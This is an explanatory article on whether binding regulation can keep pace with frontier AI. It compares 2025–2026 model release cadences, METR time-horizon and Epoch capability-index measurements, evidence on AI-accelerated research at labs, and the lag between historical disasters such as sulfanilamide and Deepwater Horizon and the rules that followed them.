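# Regulatory lag and the release pace of frontier AI models

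## The argument that regulation is too slow for frontier AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build these models, and they now release stronger ones every few months. Governments act more slowly. After an accident, officials have to establish what happened, legislators have to agree on a response, and somebody has to draft a binding rule, which is a statute, regulation or order that carries a penalty for companies that break it. Regulatory lag is the time from the harmful event, or from the rule's first proposal, until the rule takes effect. After past technology disasters, that lag ranged from months to years.

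Many commentators conclude from this mismatch that regulation is too slow for frontier AI. Tekla Emborg's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), which discusses the European Union's AI Act, describes two ways to close the gap, faster oversight or slower technology. If oversight cannot speed up, the only options left are to slow the technology or live with the gap.

### The argument in steps

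Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Binding rules follow disasters after a lag.
2. Developers release several generations of frontier models within that lag.
3. Each generation differs from the one before by enough to matter for the rule.
4. Therefore the rule comes too late.

Historical records show how long rules take to make, and release dates show how many models come out in the meantime. It is harder to establish whether each generation of models differs enough to matter, because that depends on the rule. A duty to report serious incidents still applies when a new model comes out, but a rule that lists the abilities a developer must test for may miss an ability that first appears in that model.

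*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article on environmental and safety regulation, gives a reason to doubt that new technology always needs new rules. Many innovations do harm through familiar mechanisms, such as a known pollutant or waste product, which a regulator can limit without understanding the machine that emits it. According to the article, most of the successes of the past forty years in controlling such risks were of this type. It also lists diffuse, expansive and weakly defined technological capabilities among the risks that regulators have found hardest to manage. General-purpose AI fits that description rather well, so the premise that its generations differ is at least plausible.

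### What "too late" can mean

The conclusion hides an ambiguity, since a rule can be late in three ways.

Harm may continue while legislators draft a rule. The suffering in the meantime is real, but the rule is still worth having because it prevents the same harm from then on. Car manufacturers, for example, put millions of polluting vehicles on the road before governments made them cut emissions. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts such cases as successes as long as nothing collapses or becomes irreversible during the wait.

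A rule may also describe systems that nobody uses any more. Lawyers call this the pacing problem, which is the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). In the introduction, Andrew Askland described the problem as oversight failing to keep pace with scientific and technological change. His example was privacy law, where regulations often capture "a snapshot of a technology" that has since changed. In an older example from food law, the US Congress in 1958 banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals, when scientists thought carcinogens were rare. Later tests suggested that at least half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses, but Congress did not update the statute until 1996. The EU's AI Act was nearly outdated in the same way. Emborg pointed out that the European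 Commission's 2021 proposal did not define general-purpose AI, and negotiators were still arguing over how to cover the most capable models in the last weeks of talks in 2023.

The remaining possibility is that something irreversible happens before the rule takes effect. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the parameters that anyone can then download and run, cannot take them back. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI to which more than 100 experts contributed, makes this point. A later rule cannot undo the release, though it may govern subsequent ones.

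The pace of new releases matters much more to some of these complaints than to others. It hardly affects the complaint about continuing harm, because any slow rule lets harm continue whether or not the technology changes. The complaint about outdated rules depends entirely on it. Pace matters only indirectly to the complaint about irreversible harm, because each more capable model may raise the chance of an event that no later law can repair. If someone shows only that six models will appear before a statute does, they have therefore shown, at most, that the statute may be out of date.

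### Where the time goes

Regulatory lag has four parts. Detection is the time until someone in authority knows that harm has occurred and what caused it. Decision is the time until a government resolves to act. Rule-making covers drafting, consultation, votes and, often, lawsuits. Compliance is the time a law gives companies to prepare before its penalties apply; for example, a statute's duties may begin two years after a parliament passes it.

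A lag counted from the harmful event includes all four parts. The same law's lag looks shorter when counted from the first proposal, because that count leaves out detection and most of the decision.

Different remedies shorten different parts of the delay. Compulsory incident reports speed up detection. Standing authority, meaning a legal power that exists before the emergency, can remove most of the rule-making. Emborg favoured a weaker version for the AI Act, in which the Commission would have wide powers to amend the list of high-risk uses without the full legislative procedure, subject to objection by the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states. She conceded that this may reduce democratic legitimacy somewhat. Part of the delay is time for consultation, and law that changes slowly is also easier to predict.

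Quicker detection is difficult, for a reason the British scholar David Collingridge gave in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, a government could still control it but does not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Scholars call this Collingridge's dilemma. Control gets harder partly because companies, workers and users come to depend on the technology and resist changes to it. A long detection phase can therefore lengthen the decision phase that follows.

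Collingridge thought people could still control technology despite the dilemma. His answer was to prefer technologies and decisions that people can correct later, and to keep several options open so that society never depends on one. On that view, how easily a government can revise a rule matters more than how soon it introduces one. Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with Collingridge's answer to it.

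### Releases and growth during a lag

Two formulas make the argument more exact. Let L be the regulatory lag and C the release cadence, the typical interval between successive frontier releases. The number of releases during the lag is

N = L / C

If regulation lags by 18 months and a developer releases a model every three months, that developer releases six models during the lag. Counting three developers at the same pace raises the total to 18, though many of those models will be close equivalents of one another.

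A count of releases does not show how much the models improve. For that one needs a measured quantity, and the usual choice is the time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. If the time horizon doubles every D months, then over a lag of L months it grows by a factor of

2^(L/D)

Measurements of successive models give different values of D depending on the period and method, including a fast estimate of 3.6 months and a slower one of 6.4 months.

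| Period | Doubling time | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-month lag | 3.6 months | 5.0 | 32 times |
| 18-month lag | 6.4 months | 2.8 | about 7 times |
| 18-day halt | 3.6 months | 0.16 | about 1.1 times |
| 18-day halt | 6.4 months | 0.09 | about 1.1 times |

At the fast rate, a government that begins work on a rule when the best model can handle one-hour tasks will finish when the best model can handle 32-hour tasks. Because the growth is exponential, halving the lag to nine months cuts this factor from 32 to about 5.7. Each additional 3.6 months in any of the four parts of the lag, such as detecting harm or giving companies a grace period, doubles the ratio between the task length of the model that prompted the rule and that of the first model subject to it. These figures assume that the trend holds, but Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that progress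 between now and 2030 could slow, continue at recent rates or accelerate sharply.

A model's danger depends on which tasks it can do, who can use it and what safeguards surround it, so a time horizon 32 times as long does not make it 32 times as dangerous. One doubling might let a model help a novice do something catastrophic, while the next four might only let it do longer stretches of office work. Writers on policy do not always distinguish time horizons from danger. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, used a doubling time of four months and wrote that by the 2028 presidential election the best models would be "250 times more capable" than today's (McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*). Eight doublings do give a factor of 256, but one of the two studies behind his doubling time tracks time horizons, and nobody has a unit for measuring a 250-fold increase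 in general capability, let alone in harm.

### Who holds the argument

Bengio and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that the pace of development makes it harder for institutions to build governance capacity, and they describe an "evidence dilemma" that resembles Collingridge's. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A policymaker who acts too early may entrench a measure that does not work, and one who waits for conclusive data may leave society vulnerable. This supports the claim that detection is slow relative to the technology, but it does not establish that rules come too late, since acting early also carries risks and the report recommends no particular policy.

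European specialists have endorsed something closer to the full argument. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a Policy Delphi, a multi-round survey intended more to map expert disagreement than to produce consensus. They invited 203 people in April 2024 and heard from 29, with 22 answering the first round, 19 the second, and 12 both. One first-round item was that AI development over the next ten years would be too fast for governments to keep up, resulting in regulatory gaps. 81% of respondents rated this likely or very likely, and 86% undesirable or very undesirable.

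The panel was small, so 81% represents only 18 people. Only two of the first-round respondents worked in industry; the others were academics, EU policymakers and staff of think tanks and non-governmental organisations. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that this mix may have given the panel more faith in formal regulation, which makes its pessimism about regulatory speed more striking. Despite this pessimism, 80% of second-round respondents rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation, and 84% thought adequate enforcement resources were important for keeping the AI Act current. One respondent disputed that regulation is too slow, calling this "an old argument and not universally true" and arguing that regulation states the values new technologies must meet, so a law that names no particular technology need not go out of date. Another observed that the AI Act took years to draft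 and that many people still thought it was rushed.

The argument was still common in late 2026. In *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, the technology writer Michael Parekh (2026) summarised a New York Times investigation, based on more than 20 interviews, which concluded that AI had opened one of the widest gaps ever between technology and policymaking. A British member of Parliament told the newspaper that governments think in years, not weeks or months. Two months later, *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) treated the slowness as a problem to fix and called for a new approach to governing AI.

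### Two replies

Both of the main replies grant that legislation is slow and deny that this settles the matter.

One reply is that a government can stop a dangerous model without waiting for a statute. Users reach a hosted model through servers that the developer or a cloud provider runs, so the company can withdraw it within hours. Such a withdrawal is a halt, whether a government orders it or the company chooses it. Emborg similarly urged policymakers to explore an "emergency brake" on highly capable AI. An 18-day halt is much shorter than one generation of models. The frontier moves by a factor of about 1.1 in that time, and officials are still dealing with the system that alarmed them.

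The reply rests on several assumptions. Someone must notice the danger soon enough, because a halt does not speed up detection. Either a government must already have the authority to order the withdrawal, or the company must be willing to make it. The developer must still control the model, which excludes models with open weights. The danger must come from outside use, since cutting off customers does not stop the developer from using the model internally. The harm must also stop when the model goes offline. Even if all these conditions hold, regulators still have to write a rule during the time the halt gives them.

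The other reply is that frontier AI needs so many specialised chips that few firms can make, own or rent enough of them, and a regulator with few parties to watch can detect problems and check compliance sooner. Nuclear power and civil aviation offer some precedent. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes their safety records partly to the risk being concentrated in relatively few facilities, or in highly standardised designs, under technically competent operators. In the Delphi survey, 58% of second-round respondents agreed that the EU should proactively regulate the chips and computing power behind AI, short of the 60% that Ojanen and colleagues required for a low level of consensus.

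This works only if dangerous capabilities continue to require large amounts of computing power. Ojanen and colleagues warn that rules on computing power could quickly become obsolete if models grow more efficient. Governments must also be able to find the chips and have jurisdiction over the firms that control them, and those few firms must not be powerful enough to refuse. Collingridge would have worried about that last assumption, because he thought a system of many small units was easier to correct than one that depends on a few very large, capital-intensive ones.

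## How often frontier models are released and how fast they improve

The number of models that appear while a rule is being prepared depends on what counts as a release. A company may give a small revision a new version number, or publish a cheap model that is weaker than the one it already sells. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, keeps a dated list of models that can be counted in several ways. The list includes each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one number.

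### Counting releases

The table below lists every new or updated large model that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in 2025. It leaves out their small, cheap models, such as those named mini, Flash or Haiku. If a company released two models within a week, the table counts them as one release, under the stronger model's name and date. A "new top score" is higher than the score of every earlier model. At the start of the year, the top score was 142.28, set by OpenAI's o1 in December 2024.

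| Date (2025) | Company | Model | ECI | New top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro | 135.34 | |
| 24 February | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.63 | |
| 27 February | OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 137.16 | |
| 9 April | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.03 | yes |
| 16 April | OpenAI | o3 | 146.76 | yes |
| 6 May | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (May) | 142.54 | |
| 22 May | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 143.06 | |
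| 10 June | OpenAI | o3-pro | 148.75 | yes |
| 17 June | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June) | 146.18 | |
| 5 August | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 143.84 | |
| 7 August | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 150.00 | yes |
| 29 September | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.42 | |
| 7 October | OpenAI | GPT-5 Pro | 150.33 | yes |
| 13 November | OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 150.25 | |
| 18 November | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.99 | yes |
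| 24 November | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.93 | |
| 11 December | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 152.03 | |

Epoch AI labels the first Gemini 2.5 Pro "Mar 2025" but dates it 9 April. Using a March date would change Google's median interval by at most about a week. The medians under three counting rules are as follows, with the number of models in brackets.

| What counts as a release | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | All three together |
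|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every new or updated large model | 51.5 days (7) | 65.5 days (5) | 52.5 days (5) | 16.5 days (17) |
| Only a company's own new best score | 59.5 days (5) | 65.5 days (5) | 111.5 days (3) | 18 days (13) |
| Only a new top score overall | 58 days (4) | none | 223 days (2) | 55 days (6) |

Under the broadest counting rule, each of the three companies released a large model roughly every two months, and the combined interval between releases was 16.5 days. Counting only models that set a new top score lengthens the combined interval to 55 days. That may still overstate the pace, because o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro are versions of existing models that use more computation on each answer. Without them, the median interval is 103 days.

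Version numbers are a poor guide to the size of a change. Anthropic's models gained 1.4 points from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4, but 3.5 points from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, which share a version number. Google's May update of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower than the version it replaced. Some records also beat the previous one by too little to mean much. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by a third of a point, with an error margin of more than two points either way. Improvement is much clearer over several releases. For example, the bottom of Gemini 3 Pro's range is above the top of o3's.

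For 2026, the next table gives the latest possible release date for each model, so the actual release may have been weeks earlier. Several of the dates are when METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, published its measurements, according to the log in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

| Company | Large models released after those above (latest possible date in 2026) |
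|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex (20 February), GPT-5.4 (10 April), GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 (7 October), GPT-6 Astra (9 November), GPT-6.2 Astra (30 November) |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 (20 February), Opus 4.7 (24 April), Fable 5 (12 June, when a US order took it offline), Opus 5.5 (early October), Fable 5.1 (9 November), Fable 5.2 (9 November, exact date) |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro (15 April), Gemini 4 Argon (31 October) |

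The date for Fable 5.2 comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, and the month for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. These limits are too loose to calculate the median gap between releases, but they do set a maximum for the average. Anthropic released at least six large models in the 350 days after Opus 4.5, an average of one every 58 days or less. OpenAI's six releases after GPT-5.2 were an average of 59 days apart or less. Google may have been slower, but the dates only establish that its average gap was no more than about 174 days.

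The top-scoring model also changed repeatedly. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 held the top ECI score for roughly a year after March 2023. The next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months.

Using measured values in the formula N = L / C, an 18-month regulatory lag (about 548 days) spans about 33 large models from the three companies under the broadest rule. Under the strict rule, it spans ten new top scores, or five if releases like o3-pro are excluded. Dozens of models will therefore appear before a statute does, but most of them will not be the best available even on the day they are released.

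### What an ECI point measures

No single test can follow AI progress for long, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, worked around this by joining about 40 tests into one scale covering around 200 models. They assumed that each model m has one capability number C, and that each test b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is then

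score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

which traces an S-curve. A model far below the test's difficulty scores almost nothing, a model at that difficulty scores half, and a model far above it gets nearly everything right. Fitting the curves to all the results at once yields the capability numbers, even for two models that never took the same test. Epoch AI set the published scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Twenty points is therefore the distance between the best Anthropic model of June 2024 and the best OpenAI model of August 2025.

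The top score rose by about that much again in the following year, from 154 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to 174 for Fable 5.2, which Bogaart and colleagues reported as a record. In the eleven months before Gemini 3 Pro, it had risen by 11.7 points. The annual rate therefore increased from 12.7 points to 20.5, or by a factor of 1.6. Epoch AI changed its scoring method in the meantime, but this moved most scores by only about a point. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, listed a top score of 158 on 24 April 2026, so 16 of the year's 20 points came in its last six and a half months.

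Ho and colleagues concede that a single number oversimplifies, and that companies can tune a model to do well on tests without making it better overall.

### How METR measures time horizons

Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed the time horizon in March 2025, and METR has maintained the measurements since.

METR starts by paying skilled people to do a set of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. METR then gives each model the same tasks, with six separate attempts at each, and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, the model's predicted chance of success is

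p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the time horizon.

An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about eight hours; models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. It does not mean that a model can replace an experienced employee for a day. METR compares its tasks to work for a new hire or a freelance contractor who does not know the project, and the goals are clear enough for a computer to check. Success also varies greatly among tasks near the horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of around two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

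### The estimates so far

The March 2025 study found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Later estimates gave a shorter doubling time, partly because they covered later years and partly because METR changed the tasks. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

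| Period and task suite | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original suite | 196 days (6.4 months) |
| Since 2023, original suite | 165 days |
| Since 2023, enlarged suite | 131 days |
| Since 2024, original suite | 109 days |
| Since 2024, enlarged suite | 89 days |
| November 2026 update, with new and harder tasks | 3.6 months (about 110 days) |

The last row comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which puts the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the best figure was about one hour. Going from one hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings, which over 20 months is a little over four months per doubling, somewhat slower than the paper's estimate of 3.6 months. This is only a rough check because the two measurements used different tasks, but the doubling times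 are at least of the same order.

METR needed harder tasks because the old ones had become too easy for models. By May 2026 it was warning that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Long tasks are expensive to time, and people had completed only five of the 31 long tasks in the enlarged suite, so METR estimated the times for the rest. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. Changing the suite alone had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. METR (2026) later reported that fixing a mistake in its statistics had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

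The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Raising every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line up without changing its slope. But an error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out, since METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks.

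METR's method is better suited to helping regulators plan a rule's timetable, which depends more on how fast models improve, than to helping them decide whether a particular model is dangerous, which depends more on how capable that model is.

### Tasks that need judgment

Most of this evidence concerns work that a computer can grade. Companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where software can check whether an attempt succeeded. Epoch AI found that the speed-up in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may be less general than it looks.

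Kinniment and colleagues' update added tasks that come closer to testing the judgment a researcher needs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, described two of them. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

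Data from inside the companies point to a similar weakness. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), and according to Newsroom America its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compared such internal figures with extrapolated time horizons. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. He converted ECI scores into horizons to get those numbers, so the conversion may account for some of the gap, though a factor of 33 is hard to attribute to it alone.

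How quickly regulation needs to respond depends on the hazard. The 3.6-month doubling is a fair guide to how fast models are improving at breaking into computer systems, because that task has a checkable result. Running a company or a long political campaign does not, so lawmakers probably have more time to regulate that kind of ability than the doubling suggests.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

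In November 2026 METR reported on whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased Anthropic models.

METR's central measurement used Anthropic's own version of the ECI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

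METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It had no decisive evidence for this, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves, with some putting the speed-up as high as twelvefold in informal polls. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but METR thought other non-AI factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It also noted that AI had not yet carried out major model-training work independently.

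Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models, which weakens the result. METR offered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would inflate the 1.9 figure by exaggerating the later rise. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models less to the tests than its rivals do, in which case the 1.9 figure would not be inflated.

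Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether they mattered to its findings, which is more than most outside reviewers are allowed, but a legislator reading the report still has to take the key judgments on trust.

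Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that public models alone could suggest one sudden jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress, but that companies' unreleased models rule this out. If so, the release table lags behind what the companies already have. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

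In October 2026, however, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

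A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). The two statements can both be true if AI is doing a growing share of the work while each further gain becomes harder to find, because the index would then keep rising at its old pace. But an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and the trend showed no acceleration.

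### Whether progress compounds

A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows exponentially, like savings that earn compound interest. Commentators often say that AI progress compounds, but the growth curve alone does not show that each model helps to build the next. Companies could produce the same curve by spending ever more on chips and staff.

The difference appears in the doubling time. Let x be the number of doublings so far. Ordinary exponential growth means

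dx/dt = 1/D

with D constant. If better models speed up research, D shrinks as x rises. Suppose, purely for illustration, that D starts at 3.6 months and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. An 18-month lag would then contain 6.6 doublings instead of five, and the horizon would grow 96-fold instead of 32-fold. Carried on to 36 months the same assumption gives an infinite horizon, so something would have to break it before then.

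METR's published doubling times do not show this shrinkage. The November figure of about 110 days is longer than METR's January estimate of 89 days for the period since 2024, though the two are only loosely comparable because the tasks changed. The Anthropic assessment is better evidence for feedback, since it found a higher rate of progress and a plausible link to AI. But a single increase in speed does not show compounding, because a new training method can raise the rate once without raising it further. Epoch AI dated an earlier acceleration, of about 90%, to April 2024, around the time that companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

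Forecasters have drawn bolder conclusions from the same report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of their own scenario for 2027. (Taking 80% of a twofold speed-up on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) They now expect that during 2027 AI will become good enough that a company would prefer it to its entire human research staff. Mowshowitz sees no clear bottleneck that would prevent this, but notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

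*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) directly tested whether models can come up with research ideas by asking them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. There is much evidence that AI speeds up coding for research, but not that it can supply the ideas.

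The evidence supports steady exponential growth on checkable tasks well, and AI is likely speeding up AI research at one company. The claim that this effect is getting stronger, as compounding would require, is still a forecast, but it may become testable fairly soon. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a twofold speed-up within two to three months, much sooner than a legislature could respond.

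### Equal units and slow institutions

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to measuring the speed of progress at all, because no scale of AI capability has equal units. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but a small gain on an AI test may reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Test scores can usually rank models, but they cannot show how much better one is than another, or therefore whether progress is accelerating.

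The objection applies most strongly to figures like 1.9. Stretching the lower part of the ECI scale and compressing the upper part would remove the acceleration without changing the order of the models. Time horizons have real units, but they measure how long tasks take people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the rapid growth of earlier years came from models moving through the range where longer tasks were hardly more difficult.

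Lewis's argument weakens the case about regulatory lag less than it weakens forecasts of runaway progress. A government that wants to know whether a new model can do something its predecessor could not, such as finding a route into a bank's network, needs a ranking of the models and a test of that particular ability. It does not need a ratio, such as a finding that the new model is 1.9 times as capable.

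In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change, more than capability, will set the pace of AI's effects. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. On this view, a 3.6-month doubling time overstates how quickly a legislature must move, because hospitals, courts and employers take years to reorganise their work around a new tool.

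That argument is persuasive for harms that spread through ordinary adoption, such as lost jobs or biased decisions, but less so for harm that one user can do alone. Bogaart and colleagues reported in November 2026 that in Epoch AI's offline tests, the openly downloadable model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked without human input, using security patches that had not yet reached users.

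## How long past disasters took to produce binding rules

Most figures for the regulatory lag have to come from older industries, because they have had more disasters than frontier AI and regulators have had more time to write rules in response.

The table below covers ten disasters that people often cite as the origin of a safety law. A rule's date is the day a statute became law or a regulator published a regulation, and companies may have had more time after that to comply. One disaster can lead to several rules, so the last column gives a slower rule on the same problem where there is a clear example. Where the table has a dash, officials may still have responded in other ways.

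| Disaster | Event | First emergency measure | First major binding rule | Slower rule on the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 15 April 1912 | US Navy ice patrol, May 1912 (1 month) | US law requiring a constant radio watch on ships, 23 July 1912 (3 months) | Lifeboat rules in the US Seamen's Act, 4 March 1915 (35 months) |
| Sulfanilamide poisonings | September 1937 | Recall, mid-October 1937 (6 weeks) | US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 25 June 1938 (10 months) | – |
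| Thalidomide | November 1961, when a doctor publicly linked the drug to birth defects | Withdrawal in West Germany, November 1961 (days) | US Drug Amendments, 10 October 1962 (11 months) | UK Medicines Act, 25 October 1968 (83 months) |
| Three Mile Island | 28 March 1979 | Nuclear regulator's bulletin to similar plants, 1 April 1979 (4 days) | US emergency-planning rule, 19 August 1980 (17 months) | – |
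| Bhopal gas leak | 3 December 1984 | Union Carbide stops making the gas at its US plant, December 1984 (days) | India's Environment (Protection) Act, 23 May 1986 (18 months) | US workplace rule on highly hazardous chemicals, 24 February 1992 (87 months) |
| Exxon Valdez | 24 March 1989 | – | US Oil Pollution Act, 18 August 1990 (17 months) | – |
| Enron | 2 December 2001 (bankruptcy) | Securities regulator orders executives to swear to their accounts, 27 June 2002 (7 months) | Sarbanes–Oxley Act, 30 July 2002 (8 months) | – |
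| Colgan Air 3407 | 12 February 2009 | Aviation regulator asks airlines for voluntary measures, June 2009 (4 months) | US airline safety act, 1 August 2010 (18 months) | Pilot qualification rule, 15 July 2013 (53 months) |
| Deepwater Horizon | 20 April 2010 | Drilling moratorium, 30 May 2010 (40 days) | Interim drilling safety rule, 14 October 2010 (6 months) | Well-control rule, 29 April 2016 (72 months) |
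| Boeing 737 MAX | 29 October 2018 (first of two crashes) | Emergency directive to airlines, 7 November 2018 (9 days) | US aircraft certification act, 27 December 2020 (26 months) | – |

The first major rule took 3 to 26 months, with a median of about 14, and the slower rules took 35 to 87 months. The measured lag therefore depends at least as much on which rule is counted as on which disaster is studied. After the Titanic sank, Congress took three months to require a constant radio watch and nearly three years to require enough lifeboats, and either could reasonably count as the American response.

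The length of the lag also depends on the starting date. Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in October 1957, and doctors needed four years to connect it with the injuries. The American law took 11 months counted from that discovery, but five years counted from the drug's launch. Compliance can add much more time after a law passes. The Oil Pollution Act required double hulls on tankers but allowed some single-hulled ones to keep sailing until 2015.

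During the median lag, AI time horizons would grow about 14-fold if they doubled every 3.6 months and a little over fourfold if they doubled every 6.4 months.

### Sulfanilamide: a statute within a year

In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported demand for a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder. The company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). It did not test for toxicity, and no law required it to. The first of 633 shipments went out in early September, and the "Elixir Sulfanilamide" killed more than 100 people, many of them children.

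Detection took about five weeks. On 11 October the American Medical Association heard from doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, about a number of deaths, and its laboratory then identified the poison. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, learned of the deaths from a New York physician on 14 October. It assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to the recall. They checked thousands of order slips and tracked down the company's 200 salesmen. With help from others, they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons the company had distributed.

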